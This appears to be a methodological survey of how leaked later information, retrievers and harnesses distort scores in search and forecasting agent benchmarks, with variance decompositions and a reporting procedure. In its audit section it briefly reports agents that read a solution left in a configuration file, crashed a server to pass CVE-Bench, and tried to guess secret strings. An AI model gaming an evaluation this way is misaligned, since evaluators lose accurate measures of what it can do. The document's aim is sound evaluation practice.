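Forecasting tests need old information more than most. To avoid waiting months for new events, researchers often ask models about events that have already happened and restrict the search to pages from before the outcome. They usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

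Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If information from after the cutoff date gets through the date restriction, a model can score low by reading the outcome instead of predicting it.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date-filtered search on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They retrieved roughly 100 pages per question through Google and somewhat fewer through DuckDuckGo, setting the cutoff to the date the question opened. A language model rated each page for information from after the cutoff. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained enough to support a strong inference about all or part of the outcome. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of questions on Google and 55%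 on DuckDuckGo.

Their examples show several ways for later information to get through:

- A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- A news article from 2016 had a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- A page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
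- A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened.

To estimate how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of the retrieved pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that contained no later information and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked most. The gap exaggerates the effect on a typical test, because they chose 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer and removed the harmless pages that would normally appear with it. The same model also rated the leaks, so it may have misread some pages in the same way when rating and when forecasting.

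Leakage was more common for older questions. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. The questions differed between the two periods, but the pattern suggests that a fixed set of past questions may become easier each year as more pages gain later information. Han and colleagues' study of leaked test answers also used a date cutoff that relied on a search provider's dates.

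### Why better filters are not enough

A stricter filter can check each page's text as well as its date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to block content that is too recent or reveals the answer. This could catch the updated database and the list of related stories, but the order of the remaining results may still carry information from the future.

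*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each page could predate the cutoff and still rank highly because of later events. To avoid this, the paper suggests ranking pages with simple word matching or embedding models from the period, though both may retrieve less useful pages.

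Removing a page can bias the test too. Suppose an article originally pointed towards the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. A filter that blocks the corrected version also hides the original, which might have misled a forecaster at the time. The model then looks more accurate than it would have been at the time.

Even a perfect archive can't prevent leaks through the question or the model's weights. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in 2025 answering a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model knows that the evaluator already has the answer, it can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model may also have learned the outcome in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance.

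*FutureSim* (2026) replaces web search with an archive of 7.36 million news articles and shows agents only those published up to the simulated date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an offline archive with live search screened for leaks. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of all eight models it tested. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, however, pages without later information hardly helped gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.244 with no pages. The newer agents may use evidence better, but leaks that escaped the screening would also improve their scores.

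Recording search results before anyone knows the outcome avoids much of this. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) sent queries about 150 open prediction-market questions to four search services every two days, starting in September 2026. Once the outcomes were known, they could give models exactly what each service had returned at the time. When they repeated the queries with date filters after the questions had settled, the new results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

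### Snapshots against live tests

In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), agents work on long engineering tasks and can search a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026, so a model tested next year will have access to the same pages. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the snapshot doesn't control search rankings or what a model already knows. Scores on a snapshot test can still drift, because newer models may have learned its contents in training.

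ForecastGym also preserves the rankings, but its queries are fixed. A language model wrote them when Tao and colleagues collected the results, so the models under test never choose what to search for. The benchmark can therefore compare how well models read the evidence, but not how well they search. Agents can write their own queries when a benchmark provides a search tool over a snapshot of pages, as OWE-Bench does.

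Live tests include conditions that snapshots usually lack, such as new page designs, blocked visits and recent price changes. But a failure may be impossible to reproduce once the page has changed.

None of these studies ran the same agents on the same questions both on a snapshot and on the live web, so it is still uncertain whether snapshot rankings predict live ones. Huang and colleagues' three agents and most of Kuissi and colleagues' retrievers kept their order, which suggests that moderate changes in the web often preserve rankings. But in Tao and colleagues' study, changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. If such a change helps some models more than others, a snapshot from one service could give a different ranking from a live test with another.

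A snapshot ranks agents even less reliably when an agent has been trained on it. Ishmam and Marino trained copies of Qwen-3 4B, each on a single version of their sites. The copy trained on the oldest design scored 23.0% on that design and 9.7% on a modern one. The copy trained on the modern design scored 13.6% on the old design and 20.1% on the modern one. Without this training, the model scored 22.0% on the old design and 18.8% on the modern one. An evaluator who tested only on the old design would have chosen the copy that did worst on the modern one.

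## Whether model and environment effects can be separated

When a developer changes both the model and the retriever of a search agent, the score alone can't show how much each change contributed. Even with a score for every combination, there may be more than one way to divide the credit. Chen and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus results include the four scores needed for a small example:

| | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain from the retriever |
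|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 6.87 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 20.84 points |
| Gain from the model | 11.09 points | 25.06 points | |

### Dividing the credit for a joint change

Going from Qwen3-32B with BM25 to GPT-4.1 with embeddings raises the score by 31.93 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 11.09 points and the retriever for 20.84. If the retriever changes first, it accounts for 6.87 points and the model for 25.06. The retriever's contribution is therefore almost twice the model's in the first order and less than a third of it in the second.

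The orders disagree because each change is worth more once the other has happened. The size of this interaction is

35.42 − 14.58 − 10.36 + 3.49 = 13.97 points

and whichever change comes last gets credit for all of it.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. It gives the model (11.09 + 25.06)/2, or 18.08 points, and the retriever (20.84 + 6.87)/2, or 13.86. For n changes, the credit for change i is

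φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other changes, |S| is the number of changes in S, and v is the score after making the changes in a set. Three changes, such as a new model, retriever and harness, can happen in six orders, and the calculation needs eight scores.

The Shapley credits add up to the total gain and don't depend on an arbitrary order. But with two changes, the rule gives each change half of the interaction, and no experiment could show that half is the right amount. The separate gains are also more useful for most decisions. A team that already uses GPT-4.1 would gain 20.84 points from the better retriever, and a team that uses Qwen3-32B would gain 6.87. Neither would gain the retriever's Shapley credit of 13.86, which is the average of the two.

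### Points and odds

Whether the model and retriever interact can depend on the scale used to measure performance. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one. The better retriever raises Qwen3-32B's odds from 0.036 to 0.116 and GPT-4.1's from 0.171 to 0.548. Both increase by a factor of about 3.2, so on this scale the retriever helps the two models about equally and the interaction nearly vanishes.

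A match this close is partly luck. Qwen3-32B answered only 29 of the 830 questions correctly with BM25, and the 95% confidence interval for its factor runs from about 2.1 to 4.9 if the two runs are treated as independent. The factor also varies between models, from 1.9 for GPT-5 to 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Whether the stronger model benefited more from the better retriever depends on whether the gain is measured in points or odds. GPT-5, the stronger model, gained 14.2 points, twice as many as Qwen3-32B, but its odds rose by a smaller factor.

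Percentage points are the natural unit for measuring how many more questions an agent will answer. Odds may be better for testing whether a retriever helps two models in the same way, because percentages have less room to change near 0 or 100. But the scores can't be used to tell whether the causes combine by adding points or by multiplying odds.

### Models that change places

An interaction that reverses the order of two models remains when percentages are converted to odds, because a higher percentage always means higher odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with BM25 (19.04% to 15.54%) but lower with the embedding retriever (28.67% to 33.01%). Each gap is about 1.9 standard errors if the two models' results are independent, so neither lead is certain. The evidence that the gap changed is stronger, because the 7.8-point change is about 2.7 standard errors.

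Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are a clearer case than this pair. Gemini led by 4.7 points with BM25 and trailed by 8.1 with embeddings, gaps of about 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors. The swing is more than four standard errors, which remains convincing after allowing for the 45 possible pairs among the ten models in that experiment. Which of these two models is better at search therefore depends on the retriever.

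Only eight of the 45 pairs of models changed order, all among five models whose BM25 scores were within 5 points of each other. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B kept the top three places with both retrievers. Changing the retriever can therefore reorder models with similar scores without making the whole ranking arbitrary.

### The variance of a whole grid

With more than two models or environments, listing every difference becomes unwieldy. A shorter summary splits the variance of the whole grid into a model effect, a harness effect and their interaction.

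Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. To test this, they paired each of three models with each of three harnesses. They ran each pairing twice on the same 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps per problem. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
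| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal harness kept every earlier step in the context, described all the tools at length and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised old steps, used BM25 to retrieve relevant ones, showed only the tools that suited the task, and retried temporary failures. The full harness also made the model check its work and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. According to the run records, moving from the minimal to the improved harness mostly reduced malformed actions and aimless exploration. The full harness's additions caught failed edits and patches that broke other parts of the program.

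Zhang and colleagues found that the variance of each model's scores across harnesses averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, while the variance of each harness's scores across models averaged 2.37. They report the ratio, 7.8, as evidence that the harness mattered more than the model. The order of two models also reversed between two harnesses in six of nine possible cases.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that the interaction enters both of these averages. Separating it out in the grid above attributes 16.67 of the variance (about 88%) to the harness, 1.81 (9%) to the interaction and 0.56 (3%) to the model. The harness effect alone is about 30 times the model effect, so the ratio of 7.8 understates the imbalance in this grid.

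### Whether the grid supports the claim

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they had almost the same scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the models were nearly bound to score alike. This selection is consistent with their claim, which covers only models of comparable ability, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. If models qualify only when their scores are close, they will differ little, and almost any change of harness will look large by comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of comparable ability that doesn't depend on leaderboard scores.

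The harnesses, by contrast, were deliberately different. Excluding the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. A developer choosing between two well-built harnesses may see an even smaller effect, although GLM-5.1 gained 9 points from moving between the improved harness and the full one.

Chance could also explain most of the apparent differences between models. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly close, because the variation Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 problems would amount to more than 3 points on 100. But repeating the same 100 problems can't show how the models would compare on another 100. If the three models were equally good overall, and any two of them had different outcomes on 10% of problems, the expected variance between models from the choice of problems alone would be about 3.3, more than the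 2.37 observed.

The same doubt applies to the changes in rank. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The largest gap between two models in any harness is 5 points, and even that could be due to the choice of problems.

The harness effect is better supported. All three models improved at both steps, with total gains of 8.5 to 13 points. The grid is good evidence that these harness changes help, but weak evidence for any particular ratio, since the denominator may be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 applies elsewhere.

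### Five models in five harnesses

A larger grid of models and harnesses gives nearly the opposite result. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in total. The harnesses were existing products, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with only the few changes the tasks required. All the models ran on the same local servers with a one-hour limit per task. The tasks were of four kinds: choosing and using clinical calculators, finding a fact in a long patient history, processing clinical data, and working through hospital websites in a browser.

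| Share of variance, by kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the model accounts for more than twice as much as the harness and the interaction together. The ratio that was 7.8 in Zhang et al. ranges here from 0.18 for calculators to 0.64 for patient histories. If the grid includes only the three models featured in the main results, the ratio rises to 0.82 for calculators and 1.45 for patient histories.

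Repeated runs can be used to estimate how much of the measured interaction is noise. In a grid of this size, run-to-run variation is expected to add about 0.32 times its own share to the interaction. For clinical data, where almost every attempt failed, this would account for 12.7 of the 14.1 percentage points, so there may be no real interaction. For patient histories, it would account for only 4.1 of the 14.4 points, so noise does not explain most of the interaction.

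Some interactions between model and harness are visible in individual scores. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed none in Codex and 26% in Claude Code, while Gemma4-26B completed 11% in Codex and 10% in Claude Code, so which model scored higher depended on the harness. The size of GPT-OSS-120B's lead in Claude Code is uncertain because there were only 24 browser tasks and scores in that harness varied by about 10 points between runs.

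Wang and colleagues then looked for what the harnesses changed. On the calculator and patient-history tasks, harnesses usually differed much more in how often the agent delivered an answer than in how good the answers were. A harness's average score on such tasks is

score = share of runs with an answer × average score of those answers

The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses using the same model. For example, ZeroClaw with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the time limit in 50 of 96 calculator runs, so a low score in that harness is weak evidence of how well the model does medical arithmetic. On questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type.

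To isolate single features, they built their own harness and switched off one feature at a time. Removing its planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks by 18 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 29), and the model ended its attempts after a median of 63 steps instead of 176.5. The same change made no measurable difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success (interval −8 to +8 points). This is more informative than a share of variance because it identifies a specific feature whose effect depends on the model.

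The study covers only mid-sized open models, on tasks that were often too hard for them. No combination scored above 16% on the calculators. The study also ran no Anthropic model in Claude Code and only one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, in Codex, although each company built its harness around its own models. A harness might have a larger or smaller effect on the models it was designed for.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

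Public leaderboards rarely cover every model in every harness, because testing every combination is expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore fitted a statistical model to incomplete data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data included 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, with each reasoning-effort setting counted as a separate model. The statistical model uses log-odds, which avoids some of the problems with scores near 0% or 100%.

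They ask how reliably a benchmark would rank models if someone repeated it with other tasks and harnesses of the same kind. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and for a ranking of models it is

reliability = V(M) / [ V(M) + V(TM)/t + V(MH)/h + V(e)/(t × h) ]

V(M) is the variance from lasting differences between models, V(TM) is the variance from models being good at different tasks, V(MH) is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, and V(e) is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. The harness's own effect doesn't appear because a harness that helps every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

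Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed V(M)/[V(M) + V(MH)/h]. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on the nine benchmarks in the leaderboard. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The estimated reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, compared with 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness. The same leaderboard can therefore be dependable for choosing a system but poor for choosing a model. An advantage that comes from the harness is part of what a system ranking is meant to measure, but it is a source of error in a model ranking.

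Across all nine benchmarks, the estimated standard deviations for models and harnesses were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.79 in log-odds. A change of one standard deviation in either multiplies or divides the odds of success by about 2.2. The standard deviation for their interaction was smaller, at 0.36. But the 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so we can't tell from the data whether success varies more with the model or the harness. Hardy and colleagues estimate a probability of about 50% for each.

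Harnesses probably affect which tasks an agent solves. One analysis estimates an 84% probability that the effect of the harness varies more from task to task than the effect of the model does. Two harnesses can have similar total scores but help with different tasks, which an evaluator who compares only the totals would miss.

Some evidence suggests that the separated model effects reflect real differences between models. Hardy and colleagues compared these effects with model rankings on four other agent benchmarks, leaving out overlapping tests. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of leaderboard scores. The model effects had the higher correlation in all four comparisons, but three of these involved only six or seven models, and no single difference is statistically conclusive.

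The main weakness is sparse data. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 appear on just one benchmark, so the statistical model has to estimate results for many combinations that nobody ran. Reliability also depends on which models are being ranked, since models of nearly equal ability are hard to rank even with a good benchmark.

### When the harness does the model's work

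The model's share of the variance can fall to zero if the harness makes all the important decisions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in ComtradeBench, which tests agents on collecting trade records from a deliberately faulty data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When seven models were run in this harness, the submitted data was identical.

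The original scorer hid the problem because it checked only the form of a submission, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed both the harness and the scorer. The new harness left the decisions to the model, and the new scorer compared the model's records with the true ones. Average scores for eight models then ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. With the new scorer and the original harness, every model still received a perfect score, so changing the scorer alone would not have revealed these differences.

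A harness that leaves everything to the model isn't necessarily a purer measure of the model than one with more features. Llama-3.3-70B scored zero in the new harness, but it collected about 83% of the records in a version that wrote the final file automatically. It failed at copying the data into a submission, which isn't the skill the faulty service was meant to test.

Another test used tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with three models, the four harnesses that come with it, and 15 tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's success rate by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The harness explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%.

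These figures are weak evidence that the harness matters more than the model. Each combination attempted each task once, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If all the models and harnesses were equally good and the 180 outcomes were independent, the four harnesses would still account for 1.7% of the variance on average by chance, and the three models for 1.1%. The paper reports no significant differences in its sign tests, which check whether one condition wins more often than another. It presents the results as estimates only, but still concludes from the ratio that the harness accounts for more of the variance than the model on this grid.

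### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of models probably explains much of the conflict between the first two grids. The BrowseComp-Plus results show how strong this effect can be when the benchmark and both retrievers stay the same:

| Models in the grid | Model | Retriever | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| Five with BM25 scores from 14% to 20% | 1% | 93% | 6% |

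The five models are the ones that changed places earlier: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the other five raises the retriever's average benefit only from 14.7 to 18.2 points, but leaves much less variation between models to compare it with. As a result, the ratio used by Zhang and colleagues would rise from 0.2 for all ten models to about 15 for these five. A reader could therefore argue either that the environment hardly matters or that little else does, depending on which models are included.

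Changing the units matters much less here. In log-odds, the shares for all ten models are 82%, 17% and 1%. The log-odds scale can remove an interaction between two particular models, but it doesn't make the strongest and weakest models in this grid more alike.

How much the harness matters also depends on the task. A harness that finds old information for the model can help more when the model must search a long patient history than when all the information fits in the context. In the medical study, the harness's own share was about five times as large for patient histories as for calculators, with the same models and harnesses.

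Studies also calculate shares of variance from different totals. The tau-bench figures include differences between individual tasks in the total, so the model and harness together account for only a few percent. The SWE-bench and medical grids average over tasks first, which excludes those differences. A harness share of 3% in one study and 12% in another may therefore describe effects of similar size.

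The reported shares also depend on how each study handles noise. Wang and colleagues report run-to-run variation separately, although some of it still enters their interaction term. A grid with one run per combination, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, can't separate out this variation at all. Even repeated runs don't show how the shares would change with a new set of tasks.

An effect measured in points for a specific model is easier to use in other comparisons because it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. GPT-4.1's gain of 20.84 points from the better retriever would be the same whether the grid had two models or ten, though it could change with the questions or the harness.

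## How to run and report an evaluation that separates the causes

Before the first run, an evaluator has to plan how to separate the causes. The procedure below compares scores on the same questions and, as far as possible, changes one thing at a time. It works best on a benchmark with marked evidence, like BrowseComp-Plus, but most of it also applies to the live web.

### Decide what the claim is about

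An evaluator who wants to claim that one model searches better than another has to run both in the same environment, and repeat the comparison in at least one other environment if the claim is meant to cover more than one harness. Describing a product only requires running it as customers get it. Claiming progress since last year requires running last year's model again.

Anyone making a claim about dangerous capability should name the harness and call the score a lower bound. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would raise it.

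### Record what the agent could reach

Readers need these details to know what the agent could find and how far it could go:

- the corpus or snapshot and its date, or the dates of the runs if the web was live
- the search engine, the number and length of its results, and any date filter
- the other tools, including the one that opens pages, and any supplied documents
- the blocked sites
- how the harness shortens or clears the context
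- the limits on steps, tokens and time
- the exact model version, reasoning effort and sampling settings
- the grader, and the questions that the agent actually attempted

Evaluators easily overlook problems that were not run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 80% of those 477 could have scored from 76% to 81% on the full set.

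Reasoning effort belongs on the list because its effect is hard to predict. Higher effort more than doubled gpt-oss-20B's score on BrowseComp-Plus but reduced accuracy in most of Kapoor and colleagues' runs.

The evaluator should also search the files the agent can read for answers before starting. CAISI once discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file left where they could read it.

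### Run the same model under five conditions

The questions, answering instructions, grader and reasoning effort stay the same throughout.

| Condition | What the agent gets | What the gap from the row above estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No search tool | (The starting point: memory and guessing) |
| Evidence-blocked | A search tool, with the supporting documents removed | The effect of searching when no search can succeed |
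| Standard retrieval | The full corpus | The value of the evidence with this retriever |
| Stronger retrieval | The same corpus, better ranked | The loss caused by the standard retriever |
| Oracle | All the evidence, without searching | What is left: writing queries, deciding when to stop, distracting or shortened text |

The instructions matter most in the first two rows, where they should encourage guessing to the same degree. The evaluator should also choose the stronger retriever and its settings before the evaluation, using questions that are not part of it.

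For every question, the harness should save whether a search returned the evidence and whether the supporting text reached the model.

### Cross the models with the harnesses

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in two harnesses, with the same task order, scoring, model settings and stopping rules. The harnesses should differ in a way that could plausibly affect performance, such as how they compress the context or report tool errors. If they differ in many ways at once, the results will show that the harness matters but not which part of it, so a third version with a single feature switched off is often worth the money.

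An older model is a good choice for the second model. In a live-web evaluation, it can also serve as the control for changes in the web if the evaluator has its earlier results from the same harness.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting the ratio of harness variance to model variance and the number of times two models swap ranks. The ratio depends heavily on which models are in the grid, so a report should give the four scores first.

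### Audit the trajectories and rerun what leaked

No single filter catches every copy of a test. Han and colleagues recommend combining several checks: blocking known sites in advance, flagging web addresses that could have no legitimate use in the task, searching the retrieved text for the exact question, and having language models and people read the trajectories.

An auditor who can't read every run should start with those in which the agent retrieved a page containing the question without its answer. In their study of medical benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that after an agent retrieved such a page, its chance of finding a leaked answer on a later turn was 2.5 to 6.7 times as high on four of the five benchmarks they could test. The reason may simply be that widely copied questions appear both with and without their answers.

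The audit should also cover tricks that don't involve search. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An auditor should count only tricks that worked, because failed attempts are much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string, but none succeeded.

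The evaluator then blocks the leaking pages and reruns the affected questions, along with a random sample of unaffected ones, for every model in the comparison. If scores fall on the unaffected questions, the block has probably removed useful pages. The report should give the score with the original answers, with the rerun answers, and without the affected questions.

### Report paired differences

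Two models usually struggle with many of the same questions. Comparing them question by question removes this shared difficulty from the uncertainty. For question i, let

d(i) = new model's average score on i − old model's average score on i

The lead is the mean of d(i) over all n questions, and its standard error is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of d(i). To test whether the lead changes between harnesses, the evaluator calculates d(i) in each harness, subtracts one from the other, and applies the same formula to the result. If several questions share a document, the evaluator has to treat them as a group, as Miller advises.

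Grids with missing combinations need a fitted statistical model. NIST's report AI 800-3 tests one type, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates accuracy, question difficulty and shares of variance together, and the NIST report finds that it quantifies uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches. The estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions, so the raw scores still belong in the evaluation report.

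### An invented example

A developer says its new model is better at search than its old one. An evaluator tests this on 400 questions, using a corpus snapshot from 1 September 2026. Harness A keeps every search result in the context, and harness B deletes old ones. The evaluator runs each model under all five conditions in harness A, then repeats the standard retrieval condition in harness B. That makes 12 combinations of model and setup. Running each combination three times on every question gives 14,400 attempts.

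| Condition | Old model | New model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 8% | 20% | 12 |
| Evidence-blocked | 5% | 12% | 7 |
| Standard retrieval, harness A | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Stronger retrieval, harness A | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Oracle | 88% | 90% | 2 |
| Standard retrieval, harness B | 50% | 54% | 4 |

The audit found leaked answers to five questions. The standard scores in harness A were 40.3% and 52.8% before the evaluator blocked the pages containing those answers and reran the questions, so the leaks had added half a point to the lead.

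The retriever helps both models about equally, and both read the evidence well, so neither retrieval nor reading explains the lead. The harness explains much of it, since the lead shrinks by 8 points from harness A to harness B (95% interval 3.1 to 12.9, if s is 0.50 for that comparison). With s at 0.45, the 95% interval for the lead is 7.6 to 16.4 points in harness A and −0.4 to 8.4 in harness B.

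The old model probably gained more from harness B because it had run out of context more often in harness A. In the run records, its rate of running out of context fell from 25% of attempts in harness A to 5% in harness B, while the new model's rate fell from 6% to 2%. If half of the attempts that no longer ran out of context succeeded, that would account for the old model's whole gain of 10 points and the new model's gain of 2. The new model is better at searching without filling its context, but this advantage matters little in a harness that clears old results.

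Memory seems to account for the rest. On the 300 questions that neither model ever answered closed-book, the new model leads by 7 points in harness A (interval 1.9 to 12.1) and trails by 2 in harness B (−7.1 to 3.1). The evaluator may therefore write:

> On 400 questions with a fixed corpus and standard retrieval, the new model scored 12 points higher than the old one in harness A (95% interval 8 to 16) and 4 points higher in harness B (−0.4 to 8.4). On questions that neither model could answer from memory, we found no lead for the new model in harness B.

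The results don't justify reporting that the new model is 12 points better at search. They also don't show that the two models search equally well in harness B, because the interval includes a difference of several points in the old model's favour and a smaller one in the new model's.

### What common patterns mean

The same reasoning applies to most results an evaluator will see. The last column of the table assumes that the check confirmed the likely cause.

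| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check | Claim the evaluator may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score with search is barely above the closed-book score | The model already knows the answers | Score only the questions it never answers closed-book | This test is a poor measure of the model's search |
| The evidence-blocked score is below the closed-book score | The model withholds guesses, or near misses mislead it | Use the same instructions in both; replace near misses with random pages | Fruitless searching costs this model correct guesses |
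| A better retriever raises the score a great deal | The standard retriever misses evidence | Compare how often each retriever delivers the evidence | The retriever limited this model on this corpus |
| The score is high with oracle documents and low with every retriever | Weak queries, or stopping too early | Read the queries; have another model write them | The model can use the evidence but often fails to find it |
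| The oracle score is low | The model misreads the evidence, or the answer key is wrong | Have people answer from the same documents | The model has trouble using this evidence |
| Many runs end without an answer | A limit on steps or context, or a question to an absent user | Raise the limit; read the last step | The harness lowers this model's score by a stated amount |
| Two models change places between harnesses | An interaction, or chance | Calculate an interval for the change in the lead | The ranking holds only for the named harness |
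| An old model scores higher than it did last year | New pages, leaked answers or changed software | Audit for leaks; rerun on an old snapshot | Part of the newer model's apparent progress comes from its surroundings |
| Correct answers follow pages that contain the question | Leakage | Block the pages and rerun | The corrected score, given beside the original |

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark of research agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked the user for clarification instead of starting work. The harness had no user to reply, so a run could end without a report. A real user would have answered, so these missing reports are a poor measure of how well the models do research.

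### What reporting proposals ask for

The most detailed proposal is the harness card that Zhang and colleagues want with every benchmark result. It has seven layers:

- Execution: where the agent runs, its network and file access, and its time and step limits.
- Tool: the list of tools, how the harness describes them, and how it reports errors.
- Context: the size limit, the order and compression of material, the retrieval method, and any lasting memory.
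- Scheduling: the rules for stopping, retrying and delegating.
- Observability: which logs exist, and whether anyone can examine failures afterwards.
- Verification: how the harness checks outputs, including any self-checking by the model.
- Governance: permissions, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, and points where a person must approve.

The card's context entry for the most elaborate harness in the coding experiment lists only a 32,000-token limit, summaries of old steps, and BM25 retrieval of the top five. This is enough to explain how the agent recalled its own earlier work, but the card has no field for the corpus, the date of the index, or the ranking of outside search results. Two teams could therefore fill in identical cards even if their agents searched versions of the web from different years.

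The two contamination studies cover much of what the card leaves out. Han and colleagues ask evaluators to document their search filters and audits and to report the scores after any correction. Wang and colleagues want agent providers to reveal queries, retrieved addresses and intermediate evidence, and all agents to search the same closed collection. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* audits published papers using a five-field scheme.

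| Proposal | What it covers on information access | What it has no separate item for |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Network access, tools, retrieval method, context policy | Corpus, index date, leakage audit |
| Han and colleagues | Search filters, audit method, corrected scores, trajectories | Context policy, step limits |
| Wang and colleagues | Shared collection, queries, addresses, visited pages | Context policy, reasoning effort |
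| *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* | Benchmark identity and harness, beside inference settings, cost and failures | Corpus, leakage audit |

To separate the causes, an evaluator needs the harness card plus a layer for information access that records the corpus, its date, the search engine, the blocked sites and the audit result.

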